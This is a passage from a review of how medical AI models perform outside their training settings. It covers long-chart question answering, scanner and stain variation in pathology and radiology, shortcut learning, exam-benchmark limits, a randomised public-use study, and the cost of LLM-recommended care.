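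*When Validation Fails* (Azam and Singh, 2025) reports a worse result for a combination of decision-tree models. Azam and Singh trained it on patients in MIMIC-III to estimate average blood pressure in intensive care, and tested it on 1,060 patients from the eICU database. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in blood pressure that a model explains. Guessing the average for everyone gives an R² of zero, and doing worse than that gives a negative R².

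With 22 inputs, the model's R² for systolic pressure fell from 0.248 in the Boston data to −0.024 in the outside data. Six of those inputs were missing from the outside data and had to be filled in, which might have explained the failure, so Azam and Singh trained a second version on the 16 inputs that both databases had. Its R² also fell, from 0.214 to −0.115. Recalibration raised R² to no more than 0.024, and giving more weight to Boston patients who resembled the outside ones did not help. The input that differed most between the two databases was the number of vital-sign readings per day, which partly reflects how a ward works rather than how ill its patients are.

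Azam and Singh's experiment is too limited to support their conclusion that the barriers between hospitals are fundamental. The model was weak even in Boston, and the outside group was small. In the outside test, the 16-input version also had a smaller typical error than the 22-input version (17.3 against 18.7 mmHg) but a lower R². This can happen only if blood pressure varied less among the patients used to test the 16-input version, so the two negative R² values are not directly comparable.

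Both studies used intensive care patients from the same Boston hospital and the same outside database, but the mortality models transferred fairly well. The use of different metrics may explain part of this, since poor calibration lowers R² but leaves AUROC unchanged.

### LLMs and long charts

Some hospitals now let clinicians ask an LLM questions about a patient's whole chart. The LLM works from the notes as written, so binning and code mapping are no longer a problem. The difficulty is that charts are long, much of the text is repeated, and the same event may appear under several dates.

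*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) separates the difficulty of finding and using facts in a long record from a lack of medical knowledge. It contains 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in 976 real pregnancies at a hospital in Shanghai. Each LLM was tested once with only the facts needed for the answer and once with the patient's full record up to the decision, about 31,000 tokens on average. All 17 LLMs did worse with the full record, by 8 to 23 percentage points. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. Its medical knowledge was the same in both versions, so the loss came from finding and using the facts. Five models with special medical training did no better than the general ones. Accuracy fell as the records got longer.

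*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. Its longest records had about 27,000 tokens, and one open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was 96.4% accurate on the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% accurate on the longest. Looking up a fact is probably easier than making a decision that depends on several facts. Two models failed almost completely on the longest records, but only because those records exceeded the models' context limits.

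A patient's chart can contain thousands of notes. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) used 63,878 notes from 68 adult patients at Stanford. The median patient had 400 notes, and one had 9,319. An LLM wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting each patient, along with answers from the earlier notes. Physicians checked the questions and answers, and 508 questions remained. The researchers then scored nine LLMs on fact recall, the share of facts in the approved answer that the LLM's answer also contained.

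Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, 0.78, when given as many recent notes as would fit, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.72 with the same method. These scores somewhat understate performance, because a question about a chart can have several good answers. When the team wrote alternative answers to 87 of the questions and scored each response against the closest one, average recall rose by 0.12. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

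The LLMs rarely invented anything, and 99.2% of the facts in a sample of their answers were in the chart. But they did omit facts, especially when the answer depended on more than one visit. Asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the attacks of December 2020 and May 2022 but omitted two later admissions, in June and August 2022, when the patient had normal levels of lipase, the enzyme doctors test for. A doctor with only the first half of that history could easily make the wrong diagnosis.

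Retrieval reduced the amount of text the LLM processed but did not make the task much more reliable. When software selected the passages closest in meaning to the question, the LLM processed 69% fewer tokens, and recall was as good as or better than with the recent notes. For one patient with a urinary infection, retrieval found a laboratory report identifying the bacterium and the antibiotics that worked against it, which the same LLM had missed when given the recent notes. But the drop in performance from simpler questions to those that spanned several visits was even larger with retrieval than with recent notes. Letting the LLM run its own keyword searches did not improve on retrieval, although in the Shanghai study an LLM that searched the record itself did best.

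Cahoon and colleagues suggest that an LLM's omissions may be more dangerous than its fabrications. A doctor can check a doubtful statement against the chart, but can find an omission only by reading the chart, which the LLM was supposed to make unnecessary.

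## How scans and slides differ between hospitals

Two hospitals can produce very different images of the same patient because their machines, settings and tissue preparation differ, and a model may treat these differences as signs of disease. Medical images are also much larger than the input most models accept, so developers shrink them or cut them into pieces, which can erase a small lesion.

### Where the differences enter

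A CT scanner X-rays the body from many angles, and software computes cross-sections, or slices, from the results. A lower X-ray dose is safer for the patient but makes the slices grainier, and each manufacturer's software sharpens or smooths them differently. Slices also vary in thickness. A lung nodule 6 mm wide appears in about six 1 mm slices but in only one or two 5 mm slices, where it also looks fainter because each pixel averages the nodule with the air around it.

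Before many scans, staff inject a contrast agent that makes blood show up brightly. Some liver cancers look brighter than the rest of the liver about half a minute after the injection and darker a minute or two later. A model trained at a hospital that scans soon after the injection may therefore miss the same kind of tumour at a hospital that scans later.

Slides vary before anyone scans them. A laboratory preserves the tissue, slices it a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and usually stains it with haematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) lists preservation, thickness, staining procedure and reagent batch as sources of variation. Scanners then add differences in colour, resolution, image processing and compression,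 which discards fine detail to make files smaller.

Changing scanners reduces the performance of neural networks more for some types of image than for others. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reported a drop in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner. The drop was largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. This is probably because CT has a fixed scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000 whatever the scanner, while MRI brightness has no standard unit.

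### Fitting an image into a model

Many image encoders accept only 224 by 224 pixel images. A digital chest X-ray might cover 43 cm by 43 cm with 3,000 by 3,000 pixels, so each pixel covers 0.14 mm. A nodule 6 mm wide would then be 42 pixels across and cover about 1,400 pixels. After software shrinks the image to 224 by 224, each pixel covers 1.9 mm, and the nodule is 3 pixels across and covers about 8 pixels. Training cannot recover the lost detail. At 1,024 by 1,024 the nodule would be 14 pixels across, but the model would have to process 21 times as many pixels.

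A chest CT with 350 slices of 512 by 512 pixels has about 92 million pixels, roughly 1,800 times as many as a small model input of about 50,000 pixels. Developers may process the slices one at a time, process them in blocks, or use only a few. If someone uploads only three slices to a chatbot, it can't find anything that is visible only on the others.

Slides are larger still. At 0.26 thousandths of a millimetre per pixel, a typical resolution, a piece of tissue measuring 20 mm by 15 mm fills about 4.4 billion pixels. If software shrank it to 224 pixels across, each pixel would span several cells. Pathology models therefore process the slide in patches, about 22,000 of them for this slide at half the full resolution. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a second, smaller model learns how much weight to give each vector when it combines them into a diagnosis.

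A training set with many patches can look more varied than it is. UNI's developers used more than 100 million patches, but these came from about 100,000 slides. TranSpread's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026), a press release on a Chinese review, warns that millions of patches may not represent millions of independent patients.

Radiologists also compare several images, such as this year's X-ray with last year's, but most medical models have learned from single images. In *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) used multi-panel figures from published papers as a substitute for linked hospital scans. They turned the figures into 234,956 training examples and fine-tuned a general model with 8 billion parameters on them. Its score on questions about several images rose from 73.8 to 83.8. The test had only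 150 such questions and scored how close each answer's meaning was to a reference answer, which is a looser standard than whether the answer was correct.

### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a model predicts a disease from something that happened to accompany it in the training data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) describes a well-known early example, a network trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays. Someone who knew only which hospital each X-ray came from could therefore predict pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.861.

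A network could tell which of the two sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the small metal marker that staff place in the picture to show left and right, which looks different in each hospital. The pneumonia model had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, where recognizing the source did not help.

A model can also use signs of treatment to detect a disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, examined a model that detected collapsed lungs. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one, who still need the diagnosis.

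During the pandemic, many teams trained Covid-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that such models relied on text markers at the edge of the image and on the position of the patient's shoulders. The models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

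A model can also make more mistakes for some groups of patients than for others. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) measured how often models classified sick patients as healthy. This happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The labels, which software extracted from radiology reports, may be part of the cause.

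A model corrected for such a gap at one hospital may still be unfair at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that corrections worked well on data like the training data but often failed on data from elsewhere. The models whose vectors contained the least information about patients' age, sex and race stayed fairest in new hospitals. Muneer and colleagues therefore ask developers to report results separately by site, sex, age and ethnicity, and they regard general claims of fairness without these figures as hype.

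### The same tissue on different scanners

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their machines, so the best way to isolate a scanner's effect is to scan the same slide on several machines. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), an early test of scanner effects, used a narrow model that found dividing cells in breast cancer. The model's F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when they came from different ones.

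Thiringer and colleagues tested 13 pathology foundation models and one network trained on ordinary photographs. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five scanners, two of which were the same model. They froze each network and trained small classifiers on American slides to predict the tumour's grade and three markers that guide treatment.

The classifiers' AUROC was much the same on most scanners, but their decisions changed because the predicted probabilities shifted. Agreement between scanners, measured with Fleiss' kappa, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the encoder and the task, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With a threshold of 0.5, a tumour that scores 0.55 on one scanner and 0.45 on another is classified differently. AUROC does not detect this because it depends only on how the patients rank.

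For each slide from one scanner, Thiringer and colleagues looked for the closest vector among all the slides from another. In the hardest pairing they report, the closest vector came from the same slide 81.8% of the time for CONCH v1.5, which was trained on images with captions, but only 25.8% of the time for Phikon-v2. Bigger or newer models were not consistently more stable across scanners. CONCH v1.5 also made the most consistent decisions on most tasks, but it was not among the best at predicting grade or markers.

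Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, studied the effects of both the staining laboratory and the scanner. They trained classifiers on 835 slides of 14 kinds of sarcoma and similar-looking tumours, all stained at England's Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital. They then tested the classifiers on another 280 slides from that hospital and 813 slides stained at 74 institutions. The table gives the average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses.

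| Encoder | Hospital's own slides | Slides from 74 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 0.932 | 0.869 |
| Virchow | 0.921 | 0.859 |
| UNI-v2 | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| PRISM | 0.882 | 0.811 |
| CONCH v1.5 | 0.911 | 0.737 |
| Path Foundation | 0.911 | 0.736 |
| ResNet50 (not a foundation model) | 0.821 | 0.466 |

Chai and colleagues call scanners a dominant source of the loss. But the slides from the 74 institutions all went through the same type of scanner as the training slides, so these drops must come from staining, other preparation or the mix of cases. Doctors may also have sent the hospital their more difficult cases. The results for CONCH v1.5 support treating scanner and laboratory differences as separate problems, since it was the steadiest encoder across Stockholm's scanners but among the most affected by slides from other laboratories.

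The largest comparison of hospitals is PathoROB, a public test published in June 2026 by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD and its partners. It covers 20 foundation models and about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. Simple classifiers could identify the hospital from a patch's vector with 88–98% accuracy. One classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

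PathoROB summarises this problem in a robustness index. For each patch, software finds the patches with the closest vectors, then counts those with the same tissue type from another hospital (*SO*) and those with another tissue type from the same hospital (*OS*).

Robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

An index near 1 means that patches group by biology, and one below 0.5 means that they group more by hospital. None of the 20 models was fully robust. Larger models trained on more diverse data and models trained on both images and text were the most robust. The result for size differs from the Stockholm finding, perhaps because PathoROB includes differences in staining and Stockholm's slides came from one laboratory. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025), which compared 19 models on slides from 6,818 patients, suggests that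 the diversity of the training data matters more than the amount.

### Correcting for the scanner and the stain

The simplest corrections do not change the encoder. Software can recolour the slides to a common standard, or adjust the vectors so that each hospital's average is the same. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), an earlier version of the PathoROB analysis found that even combining the two methods did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

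Fine-tuning the encoder has a larger effect. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, a method that uses a public set of 91 scans, one for each combination of 13 staining recipes and seven scanners. Every scan shows the same 46 types of human tissue. Each training step takes two of these combinations and 900 spots in the tissue. The model has to match a patch from one combination to the patch from the same spot in the other. All 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, so the model can find the right one only by recognizing the tissue.

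This raised the robustness index of all seven encoders tested. Phikon-v2 gained the most, from 0.470 to 0.836, while Virchow2, already the best, rose from 0.861 to 0.909. The researchers used the index to decide when to stop training, so its gains are probably somewhat inflated. Average AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks, including cancer subtypes, also improved for every encoder. Accuracy on PathoROB's own tissue types hardly changed, with average changes between −0.005 and +0.003. Calibration got worse for several encoders, which is a concern because shifting probabilities were the main fault in Stockholm.

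*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports similar gains for ten encoders, whose average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 with no loss on other tasks. The SPECTRA researchers objected that, as of September 2026, the preprint did not explain its training method, so nobody else could repeat the training.

A hospital may have only one scanner and no matched slides. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) estimates the scanner's effect on one region of a slide from the other regions of the same slide. The method needs paired scans for training but only a single scan in use. It reduced the distance between vectors from different scanners by 16.3–38.5%, so most of the difference remained.

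### Models that transfer well and need few labels

Some encoders already cope well with these differences. Chai and colleagues trained classifiers on slides from each of three scanners and tested them on slides from one. The classifiers built on TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed highly accurate whichever scanner the training slides came from. Adding just 121 slides from outside laboratories to the training set recovered much of the accuracy that UNI-v2, CONCH v1.5 and Path Foundation had lost, but these three then did slightly worse on the hospital's own slides.

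Pretraining helped most where cases were scarce. With one training slide for each of the 14 diagnoses, TITAN was more than 75% accurate, compared with about 7% for guessing. With eight slides per diagnosis, most of the foundation models were more than 80% accurate. All these slides came from one laboratory, so the experiment does not show that a few labels are enough for a model that must work in many hospitals.

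Narrower models can remain accurate in new hospitals even with MRI, the type of scan most affected by differences between machines. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for detecting prostate cancer in the external validation of an international multicentre study.

### General models against radiologists

General LLMs that accept images have improved quickly at reading scans. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests them on difficult cases that it also gives to radiologists. Its first test, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), scored only the share of correct diagnoses. The lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) updated the results two months later. RadLE 2.0 (2026) tested 16 models on 200 cases.

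| Test | Radiologists | Trainees | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, September 2025 | 83% | 45% | GPT-5, 30% |
| First version, November 2025 | 83% | 45% | Gemini 3.0 Pro, 51% |
| RadLE 2.0, 2026 | 988.7 of 2,000 points | – | Claude Fable 5, 758 points |

RadLE 2.0 scores confidence as well as correctness, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A correct answer given with full confidence earns full points, a wrong answer given with full confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. At ten points per case, a model that answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 120 right would score 400. If it said "I don't know" to 40 of the 80 it got wrong, it would score 800.

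This rule accounts for much of the gap between models and radiologists. In raw accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists, but the leading models gave many wrong answers with high confidence. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying which cases to leave to a human. Open models and those trained specifically for medicine answered almost every case and were often wrong.

The radiologists earned only about half of the available points, because the CRASH Lab picks cases that specialists find hard. The results are therefore weak evidence about routine work, such as ruling out a fracture. Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since the test.

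### Answers without the image

A model can sometimes answer a question about an image correctly without seeing the image, because the text may describe the patient's symptoms and history. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5 answered 81% correctly with the picture and 68% without it. Some of the 68% may reflect sound reasoning from the patient's history, as a doctor would do. But on 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the picture, GPT-5 still got 38% right from the text alone, when guessing would give 20%. It may have seen the questions in training or picked up hints in the wording of the options.

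The same team then took 40 questions and replaced each original image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. It clearly used the image in many cases, but in many others the text seems to have outweighed it.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, with three human readers. The model was right on 69.0% of its 71 cases, while the readers scored between 58.8% and 81.3% on 80 cases. If a model can answer some questions without the X-ray, a score in the human range does not prove that it reads X-rays as a human does.

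*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) compares a model's answers on an image with a lesion and on the same image after software has erased the lesion. An answer based on the lesion should change. Removing the whole image is a cruder test, since no hospital would submit a blank one. The paper tested commercial models from three companies, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and open models with medical training, on images that included chest X-rays and frames from colonoscopy videos. When a model still reports an erased polyp, its answer must come from something else, such as the wording of the question or the look of the surrounding bowel.

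## What examination scores show about clinical performance

A model that answers X-ray questions without seeing the X-ray gets credit for interpreting images, a skill it may not have. Text-only tests can mislead in similar ways, and most claims about LLMs' medical ability rely on two of them, MedQA and HealthBench.

### How MedQA and HealthBench work

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient's symptoms, examination and test results, and the model picks the diagnosis or the next step from a few options. The score is the share of correct answers, and about 60% is a pass. The best general models now score above 99%. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models, from very small open ones up to GPT-5.2, and found an average score of 78.4%. MedQA can still separate weak models from strong ones, but it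 does little to distinguish the leading models from each other.

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test open-ended answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to produce 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. Software generated some of the conversations, and people wrote others while trying to make a model fail. The tested model replies to the user's last message in each conversation, for which doctors wrote criteria for a good reply. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* counts 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Another model, GPT-4.1, grades the reply against the criteria, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

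Suppose a user writes that their father has had crushing chest pain for half an hour. The criteria might award 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance immediately, 5 for asking what medicines the father takes and 3 for plain language, and deduct 8 for suggesting driving him to hospital as an alternative. A reply that recommended an ambulance in plain language but also suggested driving would get 5 of the 18 possible points, or 28%.

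Leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). But their worst-case scores, which count only the worst of several replies to the same conversation, were about a third lower. The models were least reliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information. OpenAI reported that its models outscored doctors, but acknowledged that doctors do not normally write replies of this kind.

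### What a high score establishes

High scores show that a model has wide medical knowledge and answers well-posed questions well. This knowledge carries over to new cases. For the study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), doctors wrote ten new scenarios, and three LLMs from 2024 named a relevant condition in 94.9% of their attempts. However, they chose the right action for the patient from five options only 56.3% of the time.

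A high MedQA score does not imply mastery of medicine, even in written tests. The models Warner and colleagues tested averaged 43.9% on medical calculations without a calculator and about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist-level questions.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination of the training data with test questions can raise a score without any gain in ability. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions and would get a share *k* of the others right, then:

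score = m + (1 − m) × k

If a model would get 80% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to half the test, it will score 90%. MedQA has been public since 2020 and developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can only look for signs of memorisation.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 had memorised licensing-exam questions by giving it the first half of each question and comparing its continuation with the real second half. The test found no sign of memorisation. A close match would have been strong evidence of memorisation, but the lack of one does not rule it out, because a model may have learned the answer to a question without being able to reproduce the question's text.

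New questions are a better control for contamination. The LLMs did well on Bean and colleagues' ten scenarios, which cannot have been in their training data, and the general models kept their ranking on the private questions from NYU clinicians. Contamination probably inflates scores on public tests, but it cannot account for most of the models' medical knowledge.

### Changed wording and changed options

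*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) evaluates five small open models on 600 questions from MedQA and two similar tests. Each question came in five versions: the original, a formal one, one in plain language, one that told the model to answer as a practising physician, and the bare question with its options. The consistency score is the share of the five answers that match the most common one, so the answers A, B, B, B and A score 0.6.

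Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. Gemma 2, the most consistent model, had consistency scores between 0.845 and 0.888 but got no more than 43.5% of the questions right on any test. It gave the same wrong answer to all five versions of 77 of the 200 MedQA questions. Telling a model to answer as a physician lowered accuracy on every test, by up to 21.5 percentage points. The models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, and Hariprasad limited their answers to ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the leading models.

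In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, and by about 38 points for Llama 3.3 70B, which does not. Part of the drop may come from the format, because ruling out every other option is harder than recognising the right one, for people as well as models.

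Warner and colleagues found that reordering the answer options affected mainly the smaller models, but also Grok 4, which had one of the best overall results on their multiple-choice and calculation tests.

### Cases that arrive already summarised

An exam question normally contains every fact needed to answer it. Someone has already examined the patient, ordered the right tests and left out most irrelevant details. In practice, a doctor has to look for information step by step, and each step has a cost. This difference motivates *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026). The Shanghai pregnancy study measured part of this effect and found that all 17 LLMs did worse with the full record than with only the relevant facts.

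In a 2026 study by Marc Succi's team at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, leading models were good at naming the final diagnosis. They were weakest at the differential diagnosis, the list of possibilities that a doctor draws up while information is still limited. Succi discussed this weakness with Medical Economics.

The opposing evidence comes from software that makes a model gather information in stages. Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which the solver had to ask questions and order tests, each with a price (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). Their system, in which an LLM played a panel of doctors with different roles, solved about 80% of the cases. Physicians solved about 20%, but the researchers had barred them from looking anything up. The system also spent 19.1% less per case than the physicians,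 according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Models can therefore handle cases that begin with incomplete information, but an ordinary exam score gives little idea of how well they do so.

### Graders that are models

Physicians cannot read thousands of replies from every new model, so developers use a model as the grader, but it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it grades. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues found that LLMs were worse at grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves, and that good reference answers from people helped. Their questions were about business and finance, but the finding probably applies to medicine. HealthBench's criteria serve the same purpose as a reference answer, since checking whether a reply mentions an ambulance takes less knowledge than judging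 the whole reply.

The choice of grader also matters. When Warner and colleagues had people compare several candidate graders, the participants strongly preferred GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, for one test of diagnostic reasoning. For almost all the other open-ended tests, the team used two graders from different companies to limit the bias of either. The team also noticed that some new models can correct a poor reference answer. This may make a grade fairer, but the grader is then no longer applying the standard the physicians set.

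### Members of the public using LLMs

The clearest evidence that test scores can fail to predict performance in real use is a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday situations, each based on one of ten conditions, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on which of five actions was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed the relevant conditions.

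The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used an LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each participant received up to two scenarios, chose an action, and named the conditions behind the choice. An answer counted as correct if any named condition was on the doctors' list. The team collected 600 responses per group.

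Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models wrote in their conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named a relevant condition, in conversation | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

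People using these models did far worse than the models alone. In every LLM group, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right action. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM groups, which implies a rate of somewhat under half. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

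Much of the loss in performance happened before the model answered. In the conversations, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of cases on average, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 the participant's first message left out necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

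The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail. In another, it recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. When two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

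An even larger loss came after the model answered, because many participants who received a correct suggestion did not use it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. Some took the model's tone as evidence that it was right, and one said the AI had "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld information to test the model.

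Standard tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o, were not much better predictors. They chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results varied far less than those of real users, and for most combinations of model and scenario either all ten chose the right action or none did. How often they named a relevant condition was unrelated to how often real users did.

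The participants used the three models from August to October 2024, and all three are now well out of date. Current models score higher on medical tests, and a model that asks more questions might fix part of the problem. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better scores would help real users or only widen the gap between test results and real use. HealthBench scores cannot answer this question, because many of its conversations are synthetic, and synthetic patients were a poor substitute for people in this study. The study's scenarios were also imaginary, so the participants had no pain, fear or family member to prompt them to say more.

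### The cost of recommended care

Exam questions have one right answer and don't account for the cost of care. *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (Stanford Health Policy, 2026) describes a study, published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026, that compared the plans AI systems and physicians made for 200 outpatient and emergency visits. Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel led the study with Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and others at Stanford. The researchers gave 24 AI systems the patient's presenting information, had each write a plan, and priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates.

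The 20 general LLMs recommended care that cost an average of $314 per visit, 3.2 times the $97 for the physicians' plans. The cost ranged from $209 to $599 across the LLMs. The table uses figures from TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) and calculates referrals as the remainder.

| Cost per visit | Physicians | General LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 |
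| Referrals | $26 | $138 |
| Total | $97 | $314 |

Most of the extra testing was at visits where the physician had ordered no tests, which made up 66.5% of the sample. Depending on the system, the AI added tests at 45% to 79% of these visits, often a routine panel such as a blood count, cholesterol or thyroid test. Systems built for medicine were no better at avoiding extra tests than general ones. Telling the systems to limit spending reduced the cost but did not eliminate the difference from physicians.

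The study's notes came from MTSamples, a public collection of sample notes that does not represent any hospital's patients. The physicians had seen their patients, but the LLMs had only text, and a note may omit a test that the patient had the week before. LLMs also extracted the orders from both sets of plans, so extraction errors could affect the totals. Nobody received the recommended care, so the study did not measure actual spending or health. Some of the extra orders may have been right, since nearly a fifth of the AI plans included care that guidelines support and the physician had left out. Even so, $217 extra per visit is a large amount, and Aran concluded that a clinician still has to sort through the systems' suggestions.

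Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit tested six leading models on hundreds of scenarios based on the recommendations of Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against unnecessary care. In their study, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the models advised against the unnecessary test or treatment in 94.6% of cases and against necessary care in only 0.6% (Swan, 2026, *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*). The models did worse where doctors disagree. For example, they recommended an unnecessary ultrasound for 42.8% of small thyroid nodules that doctors had found by chance.

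The two results are compatible because each Choosing Wisely scenario concerned a specific piece of low-value care covered by a published recommendation, while the models in the cost study had to choose what to order. A model may identify a test as unnecessary when asked about it, but still include it in a plan when nothing in the request draws attention to it. The low spending of Microsoft's system, which had a price for every test, also suggests that a system's set-up matters as much as its medical knowledge.

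### Tests built from real clinical work

Developers have responded to these criticisms with tests closer to practice. OpenAI released *HealthBench Professional* in April 2026. Its tasks are the kind clinicians bring to ChatGPT, covering advice about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. A physician wrote each conversation, and at least three physicians wrote and revised the scoring criteria. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for its own best models.

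At launch, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to TokenFeed's *AI beats doctors at their own jobs*. Physicians who did the same tasks with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, scored 43.7. The RSIMed model scored about 30 at best, so the test still separates models well. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free ChatGPT users get, was close to OpenAI's best models on a group of health tests that includes this one, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*.

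The tasks in HealthBench Professional were new and cover work that exam questions leave out, such as drafting documents, but a clinician still decided what to ask and which facts to include. Doctors rarely write long chat replies and the criteria reward completeness, so the comparison with physicians has the same weakness that OpenAI conceded for the original HealthBench. OpenAI built the product, the test and the scoring system. In a separate comparison, a panel of physicians judged replies from models and from other physicians, which removed the model grader, but OpenAI still controlled the design.

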